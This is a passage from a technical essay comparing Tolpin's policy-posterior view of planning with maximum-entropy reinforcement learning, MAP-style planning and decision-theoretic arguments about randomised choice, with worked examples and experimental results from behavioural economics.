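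### A distribution over policies

Tolpin applies the idea of uncertainty to preferences in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, which appeared in February 2026 and in a revised version in August. The policy itself is the unknown. Let J(π) be the expected return of a deterministic policy π. The policy posterior gives each policy the probability

P(π) ∝ exp(J(π))

so the policy with the highest expected return is also the most probable. The posterior determines a stochastic policy as well. In each state, the probability of an action is the total probability of all the deterministic policies that take that action there. Tolpin calls the result the "optimal stochastic policy under preference uncertainty".

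This formula averages over chance before it exponentiates, so it avoids the optimism about the gate and gives the short cut the same 0.25% probability as the maximum-entropy policy. When there is only one decision to make, the policy posterior and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning always give the same probabilities.

They can differ when the agent may return to a state. Suppose an agent can finish a task, which gives a reward of 1, or wait, which gives 0. Waiting returns the agent to where it started with probability 1/2 and otherwise ends the task. The two deterministic policies, "always finish" and "always wait", have expected returns of 1 and 0, so the policy posterior gives finishing a probability of e/(1 + e), or 0.73.

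Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning gives 0.55. Each return to the starting state is another chance to choose at random, which earns another entropy bonus. If V is the value of the starting state, waiting is worth V/2, and the soft Bellman equation becomes

V = ln(exp(V/2) + e)

The solution is V = 1.60, so waiting is worth 0.80. The gap between waiting and finishing is only 0.20, the same as between Alice's two bars, so the split is again 55/45. If the chance of returning is 0.9 instead of 1/2, the maximum-entropy agent finishes with probability only 0.22 at each visit, while the policy posterior stays at 0.73.

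Tolpin describes this as the difference between commitment and resampling. An agent that draws "always wait" from the posterior waits at every visit, whereas a maximum-entropy agent chooses afresh each time. In Tolpin's own experiments, however, the agent draws a new action from the learned probabilities at every step instead of keeping to one policy. In the waiting example, the expected return is 0.73 for an agent that commits and 0.84 for one that uses the same probabilities but chooses again at each visit, because the second agent can choose differently after waiting.

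A more serious difficulty is that the posterior weights an action by how much it changes the expected return of the whole policy. Suppose a driver meets ice on one trip in a hundred, and braking early there raises the return by 5. Braking early then adds only 0.05 to a policy's expected return, so under the exact posterior the driver does it with probability 0.51. The maximum-entropy driver makes the choice after reaching the ice, where the full difference of 5 counts, and brakes early with probability 0.99. Tolpin's learning algorithm may reduce this effect, because it adjusts the probabilities for a state only when a simulated episode reaches it.

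### Blackjack, flat tyres and university courses

The algorithm runs ten candidate policies side by side. It favours those that earn more and trains a neural network to propose similar choices. A candidate picks an action on its first visit to a state and repeats it on later visits. Candidates that take the same action on their nth visit to a state get the same random outcome, so one cannot win merely by being luckier. In a small grid where the agent can slip into a swamp, the version with shared outcomes mostly moved away from the swamp. When each candidate had its own random outcomes, the agent often took the shortest path to the goal, which ran beside the swamp.

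Tolpin compares this method with soft actor-critic, the maximum-entropy algorithm, whose entropy weight acts as a temperature. Tolpin trained each method 25 times on each problem and tested each resulting policy over 10,000 episodes. The table gives the averages for blackjack, where a win has a reward of 1 and a loss −1.

| Method | Expected return | Win | Draw | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy inference | −0.19 | 38% | 5% | 57% |
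| Policy inference, rewards × 10 | −0.14 | 41% | 5% | 54% |
| Policy inference, rewards × 100 | −0.12 | 41% | 6% | 53% |
| Soft actor-critic, weight 1 | −0.32 | 31% | 6% | 63% |
| Soft actor-critic, weight 0.1 | −0.15 | 39% | 7% | 54% |
| Soft actor-critic, weight 0.01 | −0.08 | 42% | 8% | 50% |
| Best possible policy | −0.06 | 42% | 9% | 49% |

Larger rewards act like a lower temperature, so only matching rows can be compared fairly. Policy inference scores much higher at the original scale, and the two methods are about equal at the next. Soft actor-critic has the higher average at the last scale, but the difference is about as large as the spread between training runs. Both methods improve as they become less random, as one would expect when the score is expected return.

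In Triangle Tireworld, a driver must reach a goal along roads where a tyre may go flat, and only some places have spares. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for getting stuck, and −0.1 for each step. The table shows the share of successful trips on four maps.

| Method | Map 1 | Map 4 | Map 7 | Map 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy inference | 47% | 29% | 39% | 22% |
| Policy inference, rewards × 0.2 | 57% | 44% | 49% | 30% |
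| Soft actor-critic, weight 1 | 58% | 43% | 48% | 28% |
| Soft actor-critic, weight 0.2 | 50% | 15% | 28% | 14% |

Here both methods do worse with less randomness, probably because the algorithms settle on a poor policy before they find a good one. Tolpin reports that, with the original rewards, results varied widely between training runs. The definition of the posterior cannot explain the worse performance, since larger rewards shift the posterior's probability towards policies with higher returns.

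The rescaling also weakens an argument in the paper. Tolpin holds that the entropy weight is a setting to tune, whereas the size of the rewards is part of the problem and represents how strongly the agent prefers one outcome to another. If so, a driver with rewards a fifth as large is a different driver, who cares less about getting stuck. But in the experiment, shrinking the rewards improves results on the original task, as adjusting a tuning setting might.

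In Academic Advising, a student must complete a set of courses and may have to retake some after failing them. The penalty is 1 for every course, 2 for every retake, and another 5 for every unfinished semester. On the three easiest instances, policy inference had average returns of −65, −99 and −87, compared with −49, −107 and −84 for soft actor-critic. The luckiest episodes of policy inference were better on all three, but the threshold for its worst 5% of episodes was much lower on the first and third instances and nearly the same on the second. On harder instances, both methods gave erratic results or learned to keep the penalty for each semester low without ever finishing the degree.

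### When nothing remains to learn

Thompson sampling gives up some reward now to gain information for later, and that trade isn't justified on the last decision. Suppose the doctor with the old and new treatments has only one more patient, and no one will use the result. The old treatment has a 58% chance of a cure. Thompson sampling would give the new one with 42% probability, which reduces the chance of a cure to 55%. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) also says that greedier methods usually do better on problems that need little active exploration.

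Caution does not require randomness either. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that infers a posterior over rewards from one demonstration and must then cross or avoid a tile of unknown reward. Crossing has an average value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for going around, so an agent that maximises the average crosses. A cautious agent subtracts two standard deviations from the average, which lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so it goes around. Both agents choose deterministically. Randomising a single final choice can still help against an opponent who anticipates the agent's policy, as in one round of rock-paper-scissors, but it helps because of how the opponent would respond.

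It is harder to say what the agent in Tolpin's model is uncertain about. In the waiting example, the agent knows that finishing gives a reward of 1 and waiting gives 0. No missing fact could make waiting the better policy in expected return, yet waiting has a posterior probability of 27%. Thompson sampling would never choose to wait. The model also includes no observation that would reduce this probability, so it stays the same however many episodes the agent completes. In the problem with one unknown action out of ten, an agent that samples from the policy posterior tries that action only 4% of the time, as does one that uses soft Q-learning. This removes the usual reason for sampling, though it is not a fault in a planner that already knows its environment, as Tolpin assumes.

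One could defend the model by treating the rewards as an imperfect report of what someone wants. A reward gap of 1 would then mean a 73% probability (odds of e to 1) that the person prefers finishing. An agent with one chance to please that person should still finish, because finishing would be right 73% of the time and sampling from the posterior only 61%. Sampling starts to make sense if the agent can learn from the person's reaction to each attempt, which would turn the method into real Thompson sampling, although asking the person would often be simpler.

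The 2026 paper retreats considerably from Conjecture 1, which described preferences themselves as probabilistic. Tolpin and Dobkin had listed a posterior over policies almost identical to the 2026 paper's as the prevailing approach, and they tried to avoid its rewards and exponentials. Tolpin now brings both back, keeps expected return as the objective, and works with deterministic policies because one of them is always optimal. *Bayesian Policy Search for Stochastic Domains* (2020) had used a similar posterior, but only to find its peak, the best deterministic policy.

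In the 2021 account, Bob may know his own preferences perfectly and still want porridge on 40% of mornings. If the 60/40 split instead expresses uncertainty about which breakfast he prefers, he should settle on one as he learns which it is. A split that stayed the same for years would count against that explanation, unless his preference changes from day to day.

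## Whether maximising reward finds the mode of such a distribution

Conjecture 1 describes reward-maximising algorithms as maximum a posteriori approximations, so they should find the mode of some distribution of behaviours. Whether they do depends on whether the distribution is over single actions, actions together with their outcomes, fixed sequences of actions, or whole policies, because these distributions can have different modes when chance is involved.

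### Choices with certain outcomes

Let Alice's 55/45 habit be her preference distribution, p, and let the reward for each bar be the logarithm of its probability. The rewards are then −0.60 and −0.80, which keeps the gap at 0.20. If she chooses between the bars with some other probabilities, q, her expected reward is the expected log-probability

[the sum over both bars of q × ln p]

This is a weighted average of −0.60 and −0.80, so it is highest when q puts all its weight on the first bar, the mode of p. Her own habit scores only −0.69. For a single choice with a certain outcome, maximising reward therefore finds the mode, as conjectured.

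Adding the entropy of q changes the optimum, because

expected log-probability + entropy of q = −(KL divergence of q from p)

The right-hand side is zero when q equals p and negative otherwise, which is why Alice's habit is optimal under the maximum-entropy objective.

*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) calls expected log-probability an evidence objective and the version with entropy a divergence objective. An agent with an evidence objective keeps its possible futures as narrow as it can, while one with a divergence objective keeps them as broad as it can while still attaining its goals. For example, when the preference distribution has two peaks of nearly equal height, maximising expected log-probability leads to the top of the higher peak, however small its advantage, whereas minimising the divergence covers both.

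### A gamble

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions. Action A always gives a reward of 1. Action B gives a reward of 3 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. A reward maximiser takes A, since the expected rewards are 1 and 0.9. The table shows three distributions built from exponentials of these rewards at temperature 1.

| What the distribution ranges over | Weight of A | Weight of B | Mode |
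|---|---|---|---|
| Actions together with outcomes (MAP) | 2.72 | 6.03 with a win, 0.70 with a loss | B with a win |
| Actions, after summing over outcomes (marginal MAP) | 2.72 | 6.73 | B, with probability 0.71 |
| Policies, weighted by the exponential of expected return | 2.72 | 2.46 | A, with probability 0.525 |

The value 6.03 is 0.3 × e³. The first two rows exponentiate each outcome's reward separately, which produces the optimism of exact conditioning. The last row averages the rewards over outcomes before exponentiating, as the policy posterior does. The reward maximiser's choice is the mode only in that row.

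This disagreement arises only when the stakes are unequal. Tolpin compares the two orders of calculation on actions that each give a reward of either 1 or 0. If one action gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, the better action is chosen 69.0% of the time when one averages first and 68.5% when one exponentiates first. The mode is the same in both cases, because both weights increase with the probability of reward.

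Under the usual definition of marginal MAP, the gamble is a counterexample to Tolpin and Dobkin's claim that maximising reward finds the marginal MAP trajectories. The counterexample does not apply to their model, because their rule for conditioning on a distribution averages logarithms. This rule gives B a weight of exp(0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 0), or 2.46, as in the last row of the table. The mode of their distribution is therefore the reward-maximising action for a single decision. Longer tasks raise a separate problem, because a trajectory contains a fixed sequence of actions.

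Toussaint and Storkey had warned that MAP action sequences may not maximise expected return. They avoid the problem by making the probability of success proportional to the reward, which gives the right mode for the gamble. Dividing the payoffs by 3 gives A a success probability of 0.333 and B one of 0.3, so an agent that starts by choosing at random and conditions on success takes A with probability 0.526. In a longer task, one round of conditioning may still favour the wrong action because it assumes that the agent will keep choosing at random afterwards, but further rounds correct this.

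### Planning as a separate kind of inference

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues write MAP, marginal MAP and planning as versions of a single optimisation problem. The unknown is a distribution q over actions and outcomes, which need not respect the true chances. All the versions favour a q with high rewards and with outcomes that are probable in reality, and they differ only in which entropies they count. For planning, the score works out as

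expected reward under q − (1/λ) × [KL divergence of q's chances from the true chances]

where the divergence adds up over all the steps. The positive number λ is a risk parameter, equal to one divided by the temperature. Each of the other kinds of inference changes this score by one term.

| Kind of inference | Change to the planning score | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Adds the entropy of the actions in each state, divided by λ | Favours varied actions |
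| Marginal MAP | Subtracts a measure of how much actions depend on the state, divided by λ | Penalises reacting to events |
| MAP | Subtracts the entropy of the chance outcomes, divided by λ | Penalises uncertain results |

Planning in this sense still differs from maximising expected reward. At λ = 1 it also chooses B. Under the best q, B wins with probability 0.90 instead of 0.30, which raises its expected reward to 2.69. The penalty for distorting the chances is 0.78, so B scores 1.91 and A scores 1. As λ falls, the penalty for the same distortion grows.

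| Risk parameter λ | Planning score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.91 | B |
| 0.5 | 1.43 | B |
| 0.1 | 0.998 | A |
| 0.01 | 0.909 | A |
| Limit of zero | 0.9 | A |

The choice switches at λ ≈ 0.102. In the limit, any distortion of the true probabilities carries an infinite penalty, so q must use them and the score is the expected reward. Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that the problem then becomes a linear program over how often the agent takes each action in each state. This is the same geometry that puts an optimal deterministic policy at a corner of the polytope.

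Lowering λ does much less for marginal inference. It favours A once λ is below 0.102, but only slightly. The probability of A never exceeds 50.1%, and it returns to 50% as λ approaches 0. MAP inference switches to A at λ ≈ 0.6, but for a bad reason. A certain outcome has probability 1, while B's probability is split between winning and losing, so at λ = 0.1 MAP inference would choose even a certain payoff of 0.5 over B.

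Marginal MAP and planning agree about the gamble at every λ, because the agent makes only one decision and has nothing to react to. They differ once a third action, C, is added. After the agent chooses C, someone tosses a coin in plain view, and the agent wins 1.5 by naming the side that is showing. A policy that depends on the coin can win every time, but a fixed sequence such as "choose C, then say heads" wins half the time, for an expected reward of 0.75, so the best fixed sequence starts with A. Averaging logarithms does not help, because a fixed sequence still cannot depend on the coin. Tolpin and Dobkin's claim about trajectories therefore fails when good behaviour depends on events the agent will observe along the way.

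Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues prove that MAP, marginal MAP and planning have the same optimum when the environment is deterministic and the starting state is known, because there is nothing unexpected to react to. They also show that maximum-entropy reinforcement learning lies between planning and marginal inference. Adding the entropy of the actions with a fixed weight and letting λ go to zero gives the objective that Levine reached by holding the dynamics fixed.

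Research on active inference now uses the same correction. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, explain that it is needed because an agent cannot manipulate the noise in its environment. Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, start from a preference distribution over states, proportional to exponentiated reward. They show that penalising the entropy of the policy turns inference into maximising the expected log-probability of the states the agent will reach, which is the same as maximising expected reward. For this to work on the gamble, the chances must also stay at their true values, because the penalty alone would leave B ahead at λ = 1.

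A preference distribution over states has yet another mode. For the payoffs in the gamble, it assigns 84% to a payoff of 3, 11% to 1 and 4% to 0, so its mode is 3. A reward maximiser always ends up with 1, because no action reaches 3 reliably. Maximising reward therefore leads this agent away from the mode of its preferences, although it led Alice to hers.

### How much the difference matters in practice

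Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a small problem to show how marginal MAP avoids the need to react. An agent moves among six positions and must be at a goal position on the seventh and last time step. A knob starts at 5, where the agent can move exactly where it chooses, but the right move depends on its position. Each turn of the knob towards 0 makes it more likely that any move leads to the goal. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 if the knob is still at 5 and 0.33 if it is lower.

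Their planning algorithm, value belief propagation, waited away from the goal with the knob at 5, then moved there on the last step and earned 1. SOGBOFA-LC, a strong existing planner based on marginal MAP, spent five steps turning the knob down to 0 and earned 0.33. It did this even though it replanned after every step, because each plan was a fixed sequence of actions and so did not account for the value of reacting later. An exact MAP planner would earn about 0.13 on average.

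They also generated 5,000 random problems, small enough that they could compute most of the exact answers. In highly random environments, value belief propagation chose better actions than exact MAP, marginal MAP or marginal inference, although it is only approximate. In nearly deterministic ones, exact MAP and marginal MAP did better, because they are correct in that case while value belief propagation still makes approximation errors. Each problem had one all-or-nothing reward, so maximising exponential utility and maximising expected reward both meant maximising the chance of success. The results therefore show the harm from ignoring later observations, but not from optimism about large payoffs.

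The last test used six kinds of task from a 2011 planning competition, with ten instances of each. Four were almost deterministic, and value belief propagation roughly matched the best existing methods on them. It clearly outperformed SOGBOFA-LC on the other two, which were Game of Life (a cellular automaton) and the maintenance of a computer network. Their randomness was only about a fifth of the maximum on the paper's scale, so the difference between planning and marginal MAP can affect performance even in moderately random tasks.

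### The mode of the policy posterior

If the distribution ranges over whole policies, reward maximisation finds its mode, but only because Tolpin makes a policy's probability increase with its expected return. Any other increasing function of the return would give the same mode. In the gamble, A has a probability of 52.6% if policies are weighted by their expected return, 73% if they are weighted by the exponential of ten times that return, and 99.995% if they are weighted by the exponential of a hundred times it. A reward maximiser finds the mode of all these distributions, so finding the mode is no evidence that any one of them describes optimal behaviour. Similarly, a program that finds the shortest road between two towns finds the mode of a distribution over roads, but that is no reason to think an ideal traveller would sometimes take the longer ones.

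A prior can also move the mode. Tolpin and Dobkin's formula for the usual approach multiplies the exponential of expected reward by a prior over policies. They write that the mode maximises expected reward, which is true if the prior is uniform. In the gamble, a prior of 53% on B is enough to make B the mode.

Continuous spaces raise a harder problem, because the mode depends on how one measures the space. Suppose a policy is described by x, the probability of choosing A. Its expected return is 0.9 + 0.1x. With a uniform prior over x, the posterior density is proportional to exp(0.1x) and peaks at x = 1, where the agent always chooses A.

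One can describe the same policies by their log-odds, z = ln(x/(1 − x)), which is how neural networks commonly represent choice probabilities. Changing the variable multiplies the density by x(1 − x), so that each range of policies keeps the same total probability. The density over z is proportional to

exp(0.1x) × x(1 − x)

and its peak is at x ≈ 0.51, close to a fair coin. The distribution is the same as before, but its mode has moved from "always A" to almost even odds. Expected return is highest at "always A" under either description.

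The choice of what counts as equal beforehand is called the base measure. Tolpin acknowledges that the posterior needs one, and says that with infinitely many actions it is part of what gives rewards their meaning as preferences. One can keep the mode at "always A" by fixing a base measure and comparing only the factor exp(0.1x), which does not depend on the description. But this factor is an increasing function of expected return, so the claim that maximising reward finds the mode is again true by construction.

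### Counting policies

With a finite number of deterministic policies, Tolpin counts each one equally. Maximising reward then finds the mode, but the equal counting can have a large effect on the rest of the distribution. Suppose an agent can go left for a guaranteed reward of 5, or right into a corridor with twenty two-way choices. Making all twenty correctly earns a reward of 10, and a single mistake ends the task with no reward. Nothing is random, so a reward maximiser goes right and collects 10.

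A deterministic policy specifies an action in every state, including states the agent will never reach, so 2²⁰ (1,048,576) different policies go left and behave identically. The same number go right, but only one of those earns 10. That policy is the mode of the policy posterior, but an agent that samples its policy from the posterior goes left 99.3% of the time. An agent that picks the most probable first action also goes left and misses the best policy.

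Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning at the same temperature makes the agent go right 99.3% of the time, because an agent that knows the corridor makes hardly any mistakes in it. The policy posterior would give almost the same probability if all the policies that go left were counted as one, but the rewards don't determine how to count them.

### Whether the mode represents the distribution

Even when reward maximisation finds the mode, the mode may account for very little of the distribution. Suppose one policy has an expected return of 10 and a million others have an expected return of 5. The policy posterior gives the best policy a probability of

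e¹⁰ ÷ (e¹⁰ + 1,000,000 × e⁵) ≈ 0.00015

The best policy is about 148 times as probable as any other single policy, but there are so many others that an agent drawing a new policy for each episode would use the best one about once in 6,700 episodes.

Something similar happens if Alice chooses a bar independently on each of twenty evenings. The most probable sequence is the first bar every time, which is also what the reward maximiser would choose. But that sequence has a probability of only about 1 in 156,000, and on average she goes to the first bar eleven times. Each sequence with eleven visits is less probable than the one with twenty, but there are 167,960 sequences with eleven.

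If the whole distribution is the ideal, as Tolpin and Dobkin hold, a reward maximiser always does something an ideal agent would almost never do. This objection is reasonable in Alice's case, because she prefers a mixture of evenings.

A defender of the standard view can accept the arithmetic and draw the opposite conclusion. Sampling from the million-policy posterior gives an average return of 5.0007, about half the best policy's return. The mediocre policies have most of the probability because there are so many of them, which is no reason to use one. If the returns express everything the agent cares about and the agent knows them, it has no reason to sample.

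How much the two kinds of behaviour differ depends on the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by 2.8 raises the best policy's probability to about one half, and multiplying by ten makes it almost certain. A reward maximiser would choose the same policy at every scale. Tolpin treats the scale as expressing the strength of the preferences. But then someone who wants the best policy to be likely must state a stronger preference merely because there are more bad policies.

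## Whether a random choice can be better than every fixed choice

An agent that ranks gambles by expected return has no reason to sample from a policy posterior or any other distribution. An agent that strictly prefers to randomise must rank gambles in some other way, which violates one of the axioms behind expected utility.

### The independence axiom

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles satisfy four axioms chooses as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. The axiom in dispute here is independence. For any gambles A, B and C and any probability p below 1, it requires that

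A is at least as good as B exactly when pC + (1 − p)A is at least as good as pC + (1 − p)B

where pC + (1 − p)A means getting C with probability p and A otherwise. If Alice likes the first bar at least as much as the second, she must also like "the cinema if it rains, otherwise the first bar" at least as much as "the cinema if it rains, otherwise the second bar".

An agent who obeys this axiom never strictly prefers a coin toss to both of its outcomes. Suppose A is at least as good as B. If we mix each with A at p = ½, the axiom implies that ½A + ½A is at least as good as ½A + ½B. But ½A + ½A is A, so the toss is no better than A. Unlike the linearity argument, this proof does not use utilities.

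An agent whose preferences violate independence may still gain nothing by randomising. In *Deliberately Stochastic*, Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2018) note that some theories drop independence but keep a weaker rule called betweenness, under which a mixture of two equally good gambles is exactly as good as either one. Randomising can be strictly better only if the objective sometimes gives a mixture a higher value than both of its ingredients, which no objective linear in the probabilities can do. The entropy bonus in maximum-entropy reinforcement learning makes this possible, so Alice's habit scores higher under that objective than always choosing the same bar.

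### A toss between two people

The economist Peter Diamond objected to independence in 1967 with an example about fairness. A society can make either of two people well off, and the two outcomes are equally good. Independence implies that tossing a coin is exactly as good as picking one person outright. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives both people a chance. He accepted the axiom for an individual's own choices, where he thought only the final outcome should matter, but not for a society, which may also care about how it chooses. On his view, the example doesn't help Alice, because she is choosing only for herself.

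Mark Machina retold the story in 1989 with a mother who has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she strictly prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. Abigail wins the toss. Benjamin points out that his mother prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat, so she ought to toss again. If she accepted this argument, she would have to keep tossing until Benjamin won, and then Abigail could make the same argument. She answers that he has had his chance. Machina argues that someone who rejects independence has no reason, once a gamble is over, to ignore what might have happened.

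Some people do behave like the mother. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants could keep 7.50 euros and leave another person nothing, take 5 euros each, or let a lottery decide between these two options. About a third chose the lottery.

### Geometric rationality

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant argues that a single person can have the same reason to randomise, because one person's desires can conflict much as two people's interests do. He represents an agent by several utility functions, each with a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The agent ranks a gamble by

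[the product over all the utility functions U of (the expected value of U)^(the weight of U)]

This is a weighted geometric mean of expected utilities. Garrabrant calls an agent that ranks gambles by this mean geometrically rational. With only one utility function, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

Suppose Alice has a desire with weight 0.55 that only the first bar satisfies, and another with weight 0.45 that only the second satisfies. If she goes to the first bar with probability q, her score is

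q^0.55 × (1 − q)^0.45

Always going to the same bar scores 0, because one desire is then never satisfied. The score is highest at q = 0.55, where it is about 0.50. Her habit is therefore strictly better than any fixed choice, and the calculation does not use a temperature.

Garrabrant's own example is a married couple, also called Alice and Bob, deciding where to live. The wife prefers Atlanta and the husband prefers Boston. He also has an 80% chance of getting a job offer in California, which he would like much more than either city. As illustrative numbers, her utilities are 0.75 for Atlanta and 0.5 for both Boston and California, while his are 0.1 for Atlanta, 0.4 for Boston and 1 for California. The spouses have equal weight.

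| Plan | Her expected utility | His expected utility | Geometric mean | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.447 | 0.450 |
| Atlanta | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.274 | 0.425 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.663 | 0.690 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.672 | 0.685 |

The couple prefer Boston to Atlanta when California is not a possibility, but they prefer Atlanta as the fallback when there is a chance of California, because the husband already does well in most of the possible futures. This violates independence, the condition that mixing the same chance of California into both options cannot reverse the order of the other two cities. Boston has the higher plain average in both cases.

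The standard objection is that anyone can exploit such a couple. If they plan for Atlanta as the fallback and the job falls through, only Boston and Atlanta remain. They prefer Boston to Atlanta when those are the only options, so they should be willing to pay a penny to switch to Boston, which they could have chosen as the fallback for nothing.

Garrabrant replies that the couple would refuse to switch. They are updateless, meaning that they stick to the plan that looked best before the news arrived. The husband had a large chance of getting California, so it is fair that he gives way now. Being updateless blocks the money pump, but it makes today's best choice depend on possibilities that no longer exist. Garrabrant accepts this even for a couple who never discussed Atlanta before the job fell through. They would have to work out what they would have agreed to, which depends on how likely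 the job once seemed.

Critics offer a simpler description, in which "Atlanta, after he had a good chance of California" and "Atlanta, when he never had a chance" are different outcomes. A couple can then rank one above Boston and the other below it. Machina's mother can likewise distinguish between a child who lost a fair toss and a child she passed over. Once the outcome includes the relevant fact, neither case violates independence, and holding a toss becomes a fixed choice with a better outcome than the alternatives. Icard sets such cases aside because randomising then has a value of its own.

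The redescription also has a drawback. If the outcome can include any fact about how a choice was made, no preferences could violate the axiom, just as adding hidden moods to the state could make almost any of Bob's breakfasts a deterministic optimum. The mother should toss the coin under either description, so the remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call her choice.

Alice's case is different because she chooses again every evening. If she judges how well her desires are satisfied over a whole month, going to the first bar on 11 of every 20 evenings serves them exactly as well as flipping a biased coin each evening. Under geometric rationality, randomising is strictly better for her only if each evening, taken alone, must be fair to both desires, just as a couple's single house purchase must be fair to both partners.

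### Five explanations for one record

An observer who knows only that Alice splits her evenings 55/45 could explain it in several ways.

| Explanation | Why she sometimes goes to the second bar | What would be best for her |
|---|---|---|
| Error | She misjudges a small difference | The first bar every evening |
| Changing tastes | She likes it more that evening | Whichever bar she likes more that evening |
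| Unobserved circumstances | Something the observer cannot see, such as a noisy party at the first bar, makes it the better choice | Whichever bar suits the circumstances |
| Uncertainty about her preferences | She does not yet know which bar she likes more | Trying both, then settling on one |
| Deliberate mixing | She wants the mixture itself | The 55/45 mixture |

Randomness is part of the ideal only under deliberate mixing.

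Roger Ratcliff's drift–diffusion model, from psychology, is a detailed version of the error explanation. A person accumulates noisy impressions of two options until the total reaches a threshold, b, in favour of one of them. Each step adds a small push towards the better option, proportional to the utility gap, plus random noise with variance 1. In the continuous version of the model, the log-odds of choosing the better option are 2b times the push. A threshold of 10 and a push of 0.01 give log-odds of 0.20, which is Alice's 55/45 split. The softmax rule can thus describe pure error exactly, and a higher threshold corresponds to a lower temperature.

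In *Repeated Choice*, Lu and Saito study a person whose preferences change over time but who always chooses optimally. They work out which choice frequencies such a person could produce in the long run. They warn that an analyst who ignores the order of the choices may misjudge how much risk the person is willing to take.

### Two kinds of deliberate mixing

Deliberate mixing can also produce the softmax rule. In *Stochastic Choice and Revealed Perturbed Utility*, Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki (2015) study people who choose their own choice probabilities to maximise expected utility plus a nonlinear term. One version of their model maximises

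[the sum over all options of p × u − c(p)]

where p is an option's probability, u is its utility and c is a cost that rises ever more steeply with p. If c(p) = T × p ln p, this is the maximum-entropy objective again, so the best probabilities follow the softmax rule at temperature T.

A different cost can lead to a different choice rule. With c(p) = p² and a utility gap of 0.20, the best split is again 55/45, so we cannot tell from Alice's record at two bars which cost she has, or whether she has one. The rules differ when the gap is 2.20: the softmax rule at temperature 1 still gives the worse option 10%, while the squared cost gives it 0%.

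It is also unclear what the cost represents. In a 2014 draft of the paper, Fudenberg and colleagues show that the model matches the behaviour of someone who is unsure of their own utility and guards against the bad possibilities. This resembles Eysenbach and Levine's game against an adversary that changes the reward, and it makes it harder to distinguish deliberate mixing from uncertainty.

Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues study people who randomise for a different reason, which is to hedge between options. These people care only about the final distribution of outcomes. In one example, the value of a gamble is the product of two expected utilities, which is the geometric rule with equal weights.

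Adding a third bar shows how hedging differs from the softmax rule. Suppose Alice weights her two desires equally and the new bar satisfies each to degree 0.45. She never goes there, because tossing a fair coin between the original bars satisfies each desire half the time. If the second bar closes, she can no longer hedge with it, and her best mixture is 91% for the new bar and 9% for the first. Closing the second bar therefore reduces the first bar's share from 50% to 9%.

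Under the softmax rule, removing an option raises the probability of every other one, so the rule satisfies what economists call Regularity, the requirement that removing an option never makes another less likely. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that anyone with continuous preferences who strictly gains from hedging must violate Regularity in at least one case. Tolpin and Dobkin's softmax formula therefore cannot, in general, describe someone who hedges between desires. Justifying the formula requires assuming either that the person values the spread of the choice probabilities for its own sake or that the variation isn't deliberate.

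People violate Regularity in experiments, but not always in ways that hedging can explain. For example, adding a clearly inferior option can make people more likely to choose the option that beats it. Someone who hedges would never choose the inferior option, so adding it should not change their behaviour.

### The same question three times in a row

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) tested whether people vary their choices on purpose by asking 80 students in California to choose repeatedly between pairs of lotteries. In one pair, the first lottery gave 10 or 90 tokens with equal probability, and the second gave 32, 45, 45 or 56 tokens depending on the roll of a four-sided die. Twenty tokens were worth a dollar. Only one randomly selected round of the repeated questions counted for payment, so students could not spread their risk across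 rounds by varying their answers.

In the first part of the experiment, the repetitions of each question were far apart and the students did not know about them. In a later part, each question came up three times in a row, and the students knew it would. If the students switched only because their tastes drifted or they misjudged the lotteries, most of the switching should have stopped then.

When repetitions of a question were far apart, 90% of the students gave different answers to at least one question. This share fell only to 71% when the repetitions came in a row. On each question with no obviously better lottery, between 33% and 48% of the students switched in the later part of the experiment. Almost nobody switched when one lottery was clearly better. The students could also pay one token to have a computer toss a coin for them, and 29% did so at least once.

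The participants didn't seem to reconsider each time they answered. On the difficult questions, the median time for the first answer was seven seconds, long enough to think, but for each of the next two it was two seconds, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Of those who switched in the later part of the experiment, 79% said afterwards that they did it on purpose. In a smaller experiment with ten times the stakes, 13 of 26 students switched.

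Agranov and Ortoleva conclude that most of the variation was deliberate, but they acknowledge that the results could still be explained by a person's tastes changing from one question to the next, if tastes can change within seconds.

Some of the students' stated reasons also raise doubts about whether mixing helped them. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options". Only one round counted, so varying the answers replaced a single lottery with a mixture of two, whose expected payoff lies between theirs. The student chose deliberately but may have mistakenly applied a rule that works when every choice counts, such as not putting all one's savings into a single company.

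### Whether people carry out the mixture they want

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) make the most thorough challenge in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, arguing that people mostly switch when two options are nearly equal in value, as they would if their judgement were noisy. In the original experiment, the expected values differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the difficult pairs and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so the experiment could not separate difficulty from closeness in value.

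Their first experiment tested whether people vary their repeated choices because they want to mix. In Zurich, 103 participants chose four times between the two lotteries in each of 37 pairs, with the repetitions spread out. They then saw each pair again and could choose an urn that would give them the first lottery with probability 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. These are the same proportions that four separate choices can produce.

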